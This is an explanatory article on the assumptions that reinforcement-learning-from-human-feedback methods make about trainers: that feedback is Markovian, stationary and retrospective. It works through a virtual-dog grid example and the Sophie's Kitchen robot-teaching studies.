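# Independence and stationarity assumptions in learning from human feedback

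## What do learning systems assume about the person giving feedback?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program or robot learns a task from people's reactions to what it does, such as praise, scolding, ratings, choices between two attempts, or corrections. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that sets the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and self-driving cars as cases where that rule is hard to write and human judgments can replace it. Developers also use the approach to train large language models, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

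To learn from feedback such as "good dog", a program needs a model of when people give it and what they mean. Most methods use a very simple model, which assumes that the person reacts only to the current situation and action, applies a standard that never changes, and comments on something the learner has already done.

### The task

A task from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) is a convenient running example. A person trains a virtual dog in a small grid to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After every step, the trainer moves a slider that ranges from scolding and a mild electric shock at one end to praise and treats at the other, and the program records a number from −50 to 50.

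Researchers describe tasks like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has these parts:

- a set of states s (here, the cell the dog is standing on);
- a set of actions a (a step up, down, left or right);
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), a number that says how good it is to take action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

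"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The dog's route to its current cell doesn't affect where a step left will take it.

A policy, written π, is the dog's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

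Suppose a step onto an ordinary cell earns −1, a step onto a green cell earns −5, the step onto the goal earns 10, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). A dog that walks straight through two green cells to the goal gets a return of −5 − 5 + 10 = 0. The shortest route that avoids green cells takes four ordinary steps before the goal and returns 6. A longer detour with six ordinary steps returns 4. The detour is therefore better than crossing the green cells but worse than the shortest clean route. This is the order the trainer has in mind.

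The dog never sees these numbers and has to work out what to do from the trainer's signals, written f from here on.

### Three kinds of signal

The slider gives evaluative feedback, a number for how good or bad the behaviour was, but doesn't show what would have been better. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a well-known method, TAMER, on this kind of signal. TAMER treats the trainer as a function H(s, a), estimates H from the signals so far, and has the learner take the action with the highest estimated H.

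Comparisons require less of the trainer. The program shows two clips of behaviour, and the trainer picks the better one. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used version in which each clip lasts one or two seconds. For the dog, the trainer might watch the short, clean route next to the detour and choose the short route.

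In a correction, the trainer changes what the learner is doing, for example by picking the dog up and putting it down one cell to the left, or by pushing a robot's arm away from a shelf. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) classes corrections as instructive feedback because they show the learner what to do, unlike ratings and comparisons, which indicate how well it is doing.

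### The assumptions

The first assumption is that feedback is Markovian. The probability of each possible signal depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier:

P(f | s, a, everything that happened before) = P(f | s, a).

If the dog steps left from the start cell, the trainer's reaction has the same distribution whether the dog has just walked nicely for ten steps or trampled the green cells, and whether the trainer's last signal was a treat or a shock.

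A close relative of this is conditional independence, which concerns several signals together. Let θ stand for what the person wants. Given θ and the situations in which the signals came, the probability of a whole series is the product of the separate probabilities:

A learning system that models human feedback as P(f₁, f₂, …, f_K | θ) = P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, θ) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, θ) × … × P(f_K | s_K, a_K, θ) assumes that, given the parameters θ, each piece of feedback f depends only on the state s and action a it responds to, and not on the person's other feedback. The same θ appears in every term, so the system also assumes that these parameters stay fixed while the person gives feedback.

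Conditional independence still allows one signal to help predict the next while the learner doesn't know the goal. Praise for a step towards the yellow cell, for example, makes praise for a second such step more likely. The assumption is only that the first signal adds nothing to that prediction once the goal is known. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) write the same product for pushes on a robot arm, where each f becomes a corrected trajectory, and report that earlier work on learning from such pushes during a task relied on it.

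Whether feedback counts as Markovian depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) study robots that learn when to ask a human supervisor for help. The supervisor's response may depend on how much independence the robot had a moment earlier, so they add that to the state, which makes the feedback Markovian again. In principle, a designer could also add the trainer's last signal, mood and memory. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) partly do this in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, with a "feedback state" that can include the person's knowledge and level of exhaustion. But this doesn't solve the problem for a learner that can't observe how tired its trainer is.

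The second assumption is that feedback is time-consistent, or stationary. The rule P is the same at every time t, and the same for every policy π that the learner might be following:

P(f | s, a, t, π) = P(f | s, a) for every t and every π.

A learning system may assume that a trainer's standards stay the same over time and that they don't depend on the learner's skill. A dog trainer who fit both assumptions would judge a step left the same way on Monday and Friday, and whether the dog was a beginner or nearly perfect. MacGlashan and colleagues concentrate on the second assumption and list TAMER among several earlier methods that make it. H(s, a) includes neither the date nor the dog's current skill, so it builds in both assumptions. Knox and Stone nevertheless conjectured that H is a "moving target", because trainers probably expect more for the same praise as the learner improves, and they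 wanted a learning algorithm that could adapt to such changes.

Basich and colleagues are unusually open about assuming that the human's feedback comes from a "stationary, Markovian distribution". They concede that this implies a supervisor who knows the robot well from the start, which may not be realistic. They answer that the supervisor's responses will eventually settle down, as long as the robot's underlying capabilities stay fixed. This is reasonable for a robot that can already open doors and is only learning when to ask, but it doesn't help much with the dog, because training changes the dog's behaviour.

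The third assumption is that feedback is retrospective. A signal that arrives at time t refers to a state and action at some time k, where k ≤ t. Broekens (2011) describes feedback as a signal that the robot uses "after the fact", and contrasts it with guidance, which concerns future actions. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, say that earlier systems implicitly assumed people would only want to comment on past actions. A trainer violates this assumption by pushing the slider towards "treat" while the dog stands at a fork, meaning "go on, up there". A program that interprets signals retrospectively will credit the treat to whatever the dog did just before it stopped.

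Slow reactions don't break the assumption. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. One of the robots they trained makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it makes about 6 to 24 more decisions before the signal arrives. The delay is a nuisance, but k is still earlier than t, and a program can correct for it by shifting the signal back a fixed number of steps or, as TAMER does, spreading it over recent steps.

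None of the three assumptions implies the others. A trainer who always gives a treat for every third good step is time-consistent but not Markovian. One who gets stricter every morning and then keeps to that standard all day gives Markovian feedback within each day but is not time-consistent across the week. The trainer at the fork may give the same forward-pointing treat in the same cell every time, which satisfies both of these assumptions but violates the third.

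### The same assumptions in comparisons

Comparisons look different, because the trainer judges whole stretches of behaviour and never scores a single step. The assumptions come back through the arithmetic. The standard method gives each segment a score equal to the sum of its step rewards, and then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice:

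P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If two routes have equal scores, the trainer is equally likely to choose either. Between the short clean route (6) and the detour (4), the probability of choosing the short route is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Between the detour and the walk through the green cells (0), the probability of choosing the detour is about 0.98. The probability that the trainer makes both choices is 0.88 × 0.98, or roughly 0.86. During learning, the program has the trainer's answers but not the rewards, so it searches for the step rewards that make those answers as probable as possible. The fitted function is called a reward model.

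That calculation contains each of the assumptions. Every step has its own reward r(s, a), so a step contributes the same amount whatever came before it. Without discounting, the order of steps doesn't matter either. A dog that steps on green at the beginning gets the same score as one that does so at the end, if the rest of their steps match. Using one reward function for every comparison assumes that the person's standard doesn't change, and multiplying the probabilities assumes conditional independence. The score covers only what happens inside the segment, so it ignores where the dog is heading when the clip stops. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), nearly all recent work on learning rewards from comparisons of segments assumes that people choose by summed reward alone.

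With language models, people usually compare two replies to a prompt instead of paths through a grid, but much of the method is the same. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert observes that reinforcement learning expects a fixed number for each state and action, while human preferences "constantly drift". He also notes that labellers' preferences may shift as they judge many examples in a row, while the method treats their labels as independent. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a central premise of RLHF is that people can give stable judgments on the spot.

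### Four kinds of departure

Suppose the dog steps left from the start cell on Monday and gets praise, then makes the same step from the same cell on Friday and gets a scolding. At least four things could explain the change, and discussions of "noisy" or "inconsistent" feedback often fail to distinguish them.

Inconsistent feedback may be plain random error, such as a slip of the trainer's hand. This breaks none of the assumptions, because P(f | s, a) is a probability distribution and allows for mistakes, as does the Bradley–Terry model. Basich and colleagues allow for random error separately from stationarity, with a small bound on the chance that a person answers two identical queries differently. Missing signals can also count as random error. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) gives the trainer a fixed probability of responding at each step, so the rule that produces the feedback stays fixed. But correct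 feedback can also look random. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can open "push" doors but not "pull" doors, and can't tell them apart. The supervisor correctly approves push doors and refuses pull doors, but the answers look random to the robot.

Or the signals may depend on one another. On Friday the trainer had just given the dog three treats in a row and felt it was time to be strict. Corrections also depend on one another, but less arbitrarily. To get the dog round the green cells, the trainer moves it left, then up, then right again. Taken alone, the move left seems to show that the goal is to the left, and the move right seems to contradict that, but both make sense as parts of one plan. The trainer's standard hasn't changed, and the same series of events would bring the same series of signals next week, but the product formula fails because it assumes the signals are independent.

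The third possibility is drift from outside causes. By Friday the trainer is tired, or has had a bad day at work, and scolds more whatever the dog does. Lindner and El-Assady list energy, motivation and outside context among the things that can change during an interaction, and complain that most models of people in reinforcement learning are static. An extreme case, which *DQN-TAMER* also models, is the trainer who leaves before the dog has finished learning. With this kind of drift, P depends on t, and a different dog in the same cell on the same Friday would have got the same scolding.

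Finally, the dog itself may have caused the change. On Monday it usually charged through the green cells, so a step left, the start of the long detour, was progress. By Friday it knew the short clean route, so the same step was a lapse. The trainer's goal and mood had not changed, but P depends on π. MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's average behaviour in that state.

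Drift over time and policy-dependence are especially hard to tell apart because the dog improves as time passes. A trainer who praises less and less over a session may be getting tired, or may see no need to keep praising what the dog now does reliably. MacGlashan and colleagues mention both explanations. Policy-dependence is also hard to separate from dependence on history, since a trainer can't look inside the dog and has to judge its policy from what it did earlier. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to control the dog. The experimenter can keep its behaviour the same while time passes to look for drift, or give different trainers dogs with different habits and then have every dog take the same step to look for policy-dependence.

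## Why do these assumptions make learning easier?

A trainer might give a virtual dog a few hundred signals in an afternoon. That is very little data for learning a task, but the standard assumptions let the dog learn much more from it. They also make the calculations manageable. However, relying on an assumption that is false can lead to errors.

### Scoring one signal at a time

A program fits a reward model by maximising the likelihood, which is the probability of the trainer's actual signals. Conditional independence makes the likelihood a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

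log P(f₁, …, f_K | θ) = log P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, θ) + … + log P(f_K | s_K, a_K, θ).

The two route choices in the dog example had probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.98. Their natural logarithms are about −0.13 and −0.02, which add up to about −0.15. The reward function with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product of probabilities, so adding logarithms selects the same reward function as multiplying probabilities. Ten thousand choices with a probability of 0.88 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵⁵, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to store, but their logarithms add up to about −1,278, which a computer can store easily.

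Because the total is a sum, the program can also learn in batches. To improve θ, it has to estimate how a small change in θ would alter the total. It can do this by calculating the change for a random 100 of the 10,000 signals and multiplying by 100, which gives the right answer on average. Neural networks learn from large datasets in the same way, and Kaufmann and colleagues list being able to use such supervised-learning techniques directly as one benefit of a separate reward model.

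Without independence, the probability of each signal may depend on all the signals before it. For 20 signals that are each either praise or scolding, with the goal and the situations fixed, a model that assumes independence needs 20 probabilities. A model that allows any kind of dependence needs 2²⁰ − 1, or just over a million, so in practice a designer has to guess at a simpler form of dependence.

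The product can also combine different kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, imagine a robot that gets demonstrations during training and corrections once it is in use, and is then switched off early by the person. Each of these signals adds one factor to the likelihood, with its own set of options the person could have chosen and its own allowance for human error. The robot can then work out which kind of feedback would teach it most. In their experiments, demonstrations worked best early on and comparisons worked better later. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, fit one reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops by adding the log-likelihoods from a batch of each, with no hand-set weights between the types.

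Their model of stops is also an example of signals that are independent of one another but not Markovian. The chance that a supervisor stops the robot grows with the total of the robot's mistakes so far in that run, though older mistakes can count for less. In one possible setting where all mistakes count equally, the chance of a stop is 18% after one mistake and 45% after three of the same size. The supervisor's reaction to the third mistake therefore depends on the first two, but once the reward function is known, a stop in one run gives no information about stops in another.

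Multiplying separate factors can also miss information. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it, and that this choice is evidence about what the person wants.

Now suppose the signals really do depend on one another. A trainer rates the same step 100 times, and the program takes the average. If every pair of ratings has a correlation c, perhaps because one mood colours them all, the average is only as precise as the average of this many independent ratings:

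effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

With n = 100 and c = 0.1, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9. If ratings typically vary by 20 points on the slider, the program calculates a standard error of 2 points for its average, but the true figure is about 6.6. Collecting more ratings in the same mood hardly helps, because averaging can't remove a mood that all the ratings share. A thousand of them are worth 9.9 independent ratings, and no number of them is worth more than 10. It works better to spread the ratings out. If the mood lasts a day and different days are independent, ten ratings on each of ten days are worth about 53 independent ones.

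The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. Correlations that fade as signals get further apart would usually do less damage. In this example the average is unbiased, but the program overestimates its precision. A robot that uses its uncertainty to decide when to ask for help will therefore stop asking too soon.

### Planning without remembering the route

Markovian rewards make planning much cheaper. The return of a trajectory, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, can also be written as r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …), where the part in brackets is the return from the next state onwards. If neither rewards nor transitions depend on earlier events, the best expected value of that part depends only on what the next state is. Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then:

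V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)) ].

This is the Bellman equation. It gives the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to.

In the dog's grid, where moves are certain and γ = 1, the program can work backwards from the goal. On the short clean route, the cell just before the goal has a value of 10. The cell before that is worth −1 + 10 = 9, the two before it are worth 8 and 7, and the start cell is worth 6. The program has found the return of the whole route without listing the route.

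A grid of 25 cells with four actions in each has 100 state–action pairs. Ten rounds of the Bellman calculation take 1,000 small evaluations, whereas checking every ten-step route from the start cell would mean checking 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, routes. After the calculation, the dog can choose the best step from its current cell alone, without remembering how it got there.

A reward that depends on history breaks this method, because the same cell can have several values. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a simulated task called Timer. An agent moves for 100 steps, and its state contains only its position. During roughly the first half, each step inside a treasure zone gives a reward of −1, and after that each step there gives +1. The best plan is to wait outside and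 go in at half-time, for a return of nearly 50. But a reward function that depends only on position has to give every step in the zone the same reward. If the training data contain equal numbers of early and late steps in the zone, that reward is about 0, and the agent has no reason either to wait or to go in.

### Putting the history back

Adding the time to the state would fix the Timer task. More generally, any reward that depends on history becomes Markovian if the state includes enough of that history.

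The simplest way is to record the last few steps, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With 100 state–action pairs, there are 100³, or a million, histories of length three. Most of these can't happen in the dog's grid, where each move determines the next cell, but that still leaves 25 × 4³ = 1,600. For ten steps, there are about 26 million. A trainer who gives 300 signals gives an average of three for each of the original 100 pairs, but less than one for every five of the 1,600 histories. If the trainer's last rating matters too, the slider's 101 positions multiply the count by 101. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that it is reasonable to try to learn general history-based rewards.

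Often a short summary of the history is enough. In another task from Early and colleagues, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent picks up a key. The state needs only one extra yes-or-no entry, for whether the agent has picked up the key, which would turn 100 state–action pairs into 200. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) describes an algorithm that looks for such summaries by running experiments. It represents them as a Mealy machine, which moves between a fixed number of internal states and gives an output with each move. According to the same paper, tasks whose rewards depend on history are arguably more common in practice than Markovian ones.

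When nobody knows the right summary, the program can try to learn it. Early and colleagues use a neural network that updates a hidden memory h after each step and predicts a reward R(s, a, h). They train it using only the total score of each trajectory. The agent receives the predicted reward and the memory, which makes the task Markovian again for the agent. Agents that learned this way did as well as agents with direct access to the true rewards and hidden information, and sometimes better.

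This is encouraging, but the scores came from a known formula, not from people. The researchers also limited the memory to two numbers because they already knew that two were enough, and nobody knows how many numbers are needed to describe a trainer's mood. If 300 signals are too few to fit a more realistic model, one that wrongly ignores history may well do better.

### Goals that no Markov reward can express

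Even a perfectly consistent trainer can have a goal that can't be expressed as rewards for single steps. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that some tasks can't be captured by any Markov reward function. One example is "always move in the same direction" in a grid, where the agent may choose any direction but must keep to it.

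Another of their examples resembles the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A simple version has a dog that walks through two rooms in turn and must turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. Call the rewards for left and right L₁ and R₁ in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ in the second. With no discounting, the four policies have these returns:

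| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | Yes | L₁ + R₂ |
| Right, then left | Yes | R₁ + L₂ |
| Left both times | No | L₁ + L₂ |
| Right both times | No | R₁ + R₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, the unacceptable ones will be optimal too.

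Such tasks aren't rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, usually for environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The check is efficient, and it either finds a reward function that works or shows that none exists.

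Some of the counterexamples are more worrying than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them, but this hardly matters because they behave identically. The two-room task is more serious because its policies behave differently.

A designer can get around this limit by adding history to the state. If the dog's state in the second room includes its first turn, a reward of 1 for turning the other way expresses the task exactly, though this splits the second room into two states. A designer can also use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards picks it out.

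A trainer with the two-room goal praises a left turn in the second room if the dog has just turned right, and scolds it if the dog has just turned left. If a program is given only the room and the turn, this consistent trainer's feedback will appear contradictory.

### Pooling old and new ratings

If the trainer's standard never changes, an old rating is as useful as a new one. TAMER takes advantage of this when it estimates the trainer's function H(s, a). Zhang and colleagues describe a version that uses all the feedback so far and chooses the estimate Ĥ with the smallest total squared error:

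minimise the sum over t of [Ĥ(s_t, a_t) − f_t]².

If the program keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, each estimate is the average of the ratings for that pair. If the ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, 25 ratings from one day give a standard error of 4 points. Pooling the ratings from four such days halves the standard error to 2 points.

A fixed reward function also gives the learner a fixed target. Zhang and colleagues note that it makes the "best policy" well defined in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the reward function changed, a policy could be the best on Monday and a poor one on Friday, even if the task and the dog stayed the same.

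Pooling ratings can give a misleading estimate when the trainer's standard changes. Suppose an action gets +1 each time in the first half of training and −1 each time in the second half, with 50 ratings in each. The pooled estimate is 0, the same as we would expect if the trainer had chosen between +1 and −1 at random. By then the trainer dislikes the action every time, but the program still ranks it above an action that has always received −0.2. The estimate also recovers slowly, since it takes a total of 150 ratings of −1 after the original 50 ratings of +1 to bring the average down to −0.5.

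Zhang and colleagues report an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues (2011) in which a program used a trainer's signals of +0.5 and −0.5 directly as rewards and treated silence as 0. The program learned useful policies from consistent feedback, but the policies got worse when the feedback became less consistent.

Many modern programs also store past steps and their rewards in a "replay buffer" and learn from them repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines what happens to this buffer when a designer revises extra rewards during training. Keeping the original rewards preserves an accurate record, but each batch then mixes rewards from different versions of the rule. Recomputing them all under the latest version makes the batch consistent, but the learning problem then changes every time the rule does. Emptying the buffer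 at each change avoids the mixture but throws away data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which trade-off matters most in practice.

When a human trainer's standard changes, the program has no formula for the new one, so the trainer would have to watch and rate the same behaviour again to update the old ratings. The program can instead give old ratings less weight, but then it has less data to average.

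### Knowing what a signal refers to

The retrospective assumption lets the program search only past actions for the one a signal refers to. With the usual reaction times, a signal to the robot that decides every 33 milliseconds could refer to any of about 19 recent decisions, which is a manageable number. If the signal might also concern the future, the candidates include actions that the robot hasn't taken yet. The program would have to keep several interpretations open and wait to see what the robot does next.

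Assuming that all signals refer to past actions avoids this, but the program can then learn the wrong lesson from forward-looking signals. Suppose the dog keeps stepping back from the correct path to a fork, which the trainer considers a small mistake worth −10. The trainer gives that rating 15 times, but five other times gives +50 to encourage the dog to set off again in the right direction. The program credits all 20 signals to the step back, and their average is (15 × −10 + 5 × 50) / 20 = +5, so the dog learns that stepping back to the fork is a good idea.

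### Does feedback settle down?

Basich and colleagues expect feedback to become stable if the robot's abilities stay fixed. Their robot chooses among four levels of autonomy. It can leave an action to a person, ask for approval first, act while someone watches and can take over, or act alone. It learns how the supervisor tends to respond in each situation and uses this to find the most efficient level, counting the supervisor's effort. It needs permission before trying a level it isn't currently allowed to use.

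The robot will provably end up at the best level in every situation if the supervisor's responses come from a fixed distribution and the robot's estimates of them converge. The proof also requires that every situation keeps coming up and that the supervisor is willing to allow each level on the way to the best one.

Once a real supervisor's responses have settled, early mistakes matter less as more feedback comes in. For example, a supervisor might refuse 60% of the first 50 requests and 10% of all later ones. The overall refusal rate would then be 15% after 500 requests and 10.5% after 5,000. Basich and colleagues suggest helping responses settle sooner by letting supervisors watch the robot during a training phase and giving them standard criteria for their feedback.

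Even if a robot's abilities are fixed, its supervisor's expectations may settle only after the robot has done most of its learning. In a simulated delivery task, the robot came close to the best levels after about 275 signals when it repeated one delivery, and after about 375 when its deliveries varied. Most of the signals came in the early episodes, when a real supervisor's expectations are least settled.

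Some early mistakes may also never be corrected. When the simulated robot repeated one delivery, it stopped visiting most places. It reached the best level in almost all the states it could still get to, but in only about 90% of all states. If a supervisor wrongly refuses a few requests at a door and the robot starts taking another route, it may never find out that the supervisor has changed their mind. Basich and colleagues also acknowledge that a supervisor who doesn't understand the robot's abilities may hold it to a lower level than it could handle.

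With a learner like the dog, the feedback and the behaviour can keep changing each other. Suppose the trainer gives a good step +1 until the dog takes it reliably, and then stops reacting, which the program records as 0. After 50 praises and 150 silences, the step's average is 0.25. If a slightly worse step has always received 0.3, the program switches to that one. The trainer notices the lapse and praises the good step whenever the dog tries it. Fifteen more praises bring its average back above 0.3, the dog becomes reliable again, and the trainer stops reacting again, so neither the feedback nor the behaviour settles.

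A designer can partly avoid this problem by collecting feedback in rounds. The program keeps the policy fixed while the trainer rates it, then updates it at the end of the round. Within a round, the dog's improvement can't change the ratings, although the trainer's fatigue still can. But the dog's policy differs from round to round, so the problem returns when the program pools ratings across rounds.

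## Do people reward only what has already happened?

The retrospective assumption is about what a person means by a signal, but a slider doesn't record whether a reward is for the last step or the next one. In 2006 Thomaz, Breazeal and Guy Hoffman partly solved this problem by building a video game in which players could click on the object their message was about.

### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

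In the game Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated robot called Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. The robot has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and send the robot back to the start.

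Eighteen people trained the robot, and all but one succeeded. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread. They could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment without interrupting the robot. The instructions called these rewards "feedback messages" and told players that they couldn't tell the robot what to do. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could bake alone at the end.

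A player could make a reward "object-specific" by clicking on an object while sending the reward. The learning algorithm treated these rewards like any others, because the researchers only wanted to see what people would point at.

If people were commenting only on the past, most of their object-specific rewards should have been for the object the robot had just used. For eight of the players, fewer than half were. This suggests that these players weren't rewarding only what had already happened, but they might also have been commenting late on something the robot did a few steps earlier.

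The researchers therefore looked for a case with only one sensible reading. Suppose the robot is facing the shelf, where the bowl sits empty, and the player sends a positive reward about the bowl. The bowl was already there and empty when the game began, and the robot makes progress by picking it up and filling it. No good plan involves putting an empty bowl back, so the robot has done nothing with the bowl that deserves praise. The player must be asking the robot to use the bowl next. The same reasoning applies to the empty tray.

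Fifteen of the 18 players sent rewards of this kind. In interviews, many said they used object-specific rewards to show the robot which object to go for, while others said they never understood what these rewards did.

The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, it adds 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × the best estimate in the next state − the old estimate) to the estimate for that step. Suppose all the estimates are still 0, the robot has just put the flour back on the shelf, and a player rewards the bowl with +1 because they want the robot to pick it up. The robot instead learns to put the flour back, because the estimate for that action rises to 0.3 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.3 while the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0.

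The empty-bowl test is good evidence that people use rewards to guide future actions, but weak evidence of how often they do it. The test detects guidance in only one situation. A player who rewards the spoon to get the robot to stir may look exactly like one who is praising the way it picked up the spoon. The sample is also small. Even if the players were a random sample of the public, 15 out of 18 would be consistent with anywhere from about 60% to 95% of people behaving this way.

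The interface may also have encouraged people to reward future actions. The instructions explained a click on an object as "Sophie, this is what I'm talking about", which could refer to the past or the future. Clickable objects in front of a robot that is about to choose one also look like a menu of options for it. With a plain slider, people couldn't have pointed at an object, though they might still have moved the slider up to mean "go on".

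### Encouragement, and learning how the robot learns

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already leaned towards positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly, so its improvement doesn't fully explain the skew. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that players may have wanted to motivate the robot. If so, some of these rewards weren't responses to any particular action, which is another way to violate the retrospective assumption. Thomaz and Breazeal also suggest that players gave up on negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them. The study's results fit both explanations.

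The ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of training, although an earlier study of a different learning program had led the researchers to expect fewer rewards as training went on. The ratio averaged 0.77 over whole sessions, and by the third quarter it was close to or above 1 for many players. Some said that they gave more rewards once they realised that the rewards were working. Q-learning often shows little improvement until the robot starts a new attempt, and many players worked this out for themselves. The increase came late in training, when rewards help this kind of algorithm less than they do early on. Some of the extra rewards also had no effect, because the program used only the last reward a player sent within each step. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

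Many people tried object-specific rewards at first but later stopped, saying that they "did not seem to be working". The algorithm did in fact ignore these clicks. Their stopping complicates the main result, because it suggests that people guide a learner more when it seems to respond. But they may not have stopped guiding altogether. A player who gave up clicking on the bowl could still have sent a general reward to mean "yes, that way", and the game's records would show it as ordinary feedback.

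People can also be fooled about whether a robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on robot teaching. In some of the experiments, the robot learned nothing from its teacher, but scripted gaze and movements made it look as though it did. The teachers changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing, even though nothing they did changed how the robot behaved. The amount of guidance an experimenter records may therefore depend heavily on how the learner appears.

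### What people would do without an interface

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, used no interface that could invite guidance. They showed 34 people videos of two robots learning by trial and error. One cleaned an 8 × 8 grid without hitting the furniture, and the other was a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. Each person watched an early, a middle and a late stage of each robot's training and wrote down how they would help it learn better, which produced 204 answers.

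Some people would have praised or punished the robot, and the researchers describe this feedback as being about past behaviour or behaviour the person assumed was coming. Others would have corrected the robot, demonstrated the task, given it a map or deliberately left it alone. Many would have stepped in before any mistake, for example by telling the robot where the vases were. A few wanted to improve the robot itself by adding a sensor or a better gripper.

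This makes it less likely that forward-looking teaching occurs only because people could click on bowls. But asking people how they would help a robot also encourages advice about the future, and nobody in this study was watching a live robot and pressing a button to reward it. Hilpert and colleagues can show what kinds of teaching come to mind, but not what share of real-time rewards would be about future actions.

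Asking people what they mean each time they give a reward would be more direct. For a different problem, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach concepts to a learning system and state their intention at every step. One group of 50 then got feedback that took these intentions into account, a second was told only whether the system had been taught anything, and a third got no feedback. The same approach could show which rewards people mean as guidance, although having to explain every reward might change how people give them.

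### Giving guidance its own button

If people want to give guidance as well as feedback, a designer can provide a separate input for each. For a follow-up study, Thomaz and Breazeal made a second version of Sophie's Kitchen in which the left mouse button sends feedback and the right one sends guidance. If the player right-clicks on an object just before the robot acts, the algorithm tries to choose an action that involves that object.

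This can save a lot of searching. At the start of the game, the robot has seven options: turn left, turn right, or pick up one of the five objects. Choosing at random, it picks up the bowl one time in seven. After a right-click on the bowl, picking it up is the only option left. The click changes what the robot does next, and the program doesn't count it as praise for the previous step.

The new version also shows players when guidance would be useful. When several actions seem equally good, the robot looks back and forth between the objects before choosing. After negative feedback, it tries to undo its last action so players can see that their message had an effect. Players can also send general encouragement separately from feedback on a specific action.

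Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) proposed a different kind of forward-looking signal in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*. During informal tests of TAMER, they too had noticed trainers giving feedback on actions that hadn't happened yet. They attributed this to people reacting to what a learner seems about to do. For example, an adult who sees a child walking towards a dangerous road will shout before the child has done anything wrong.

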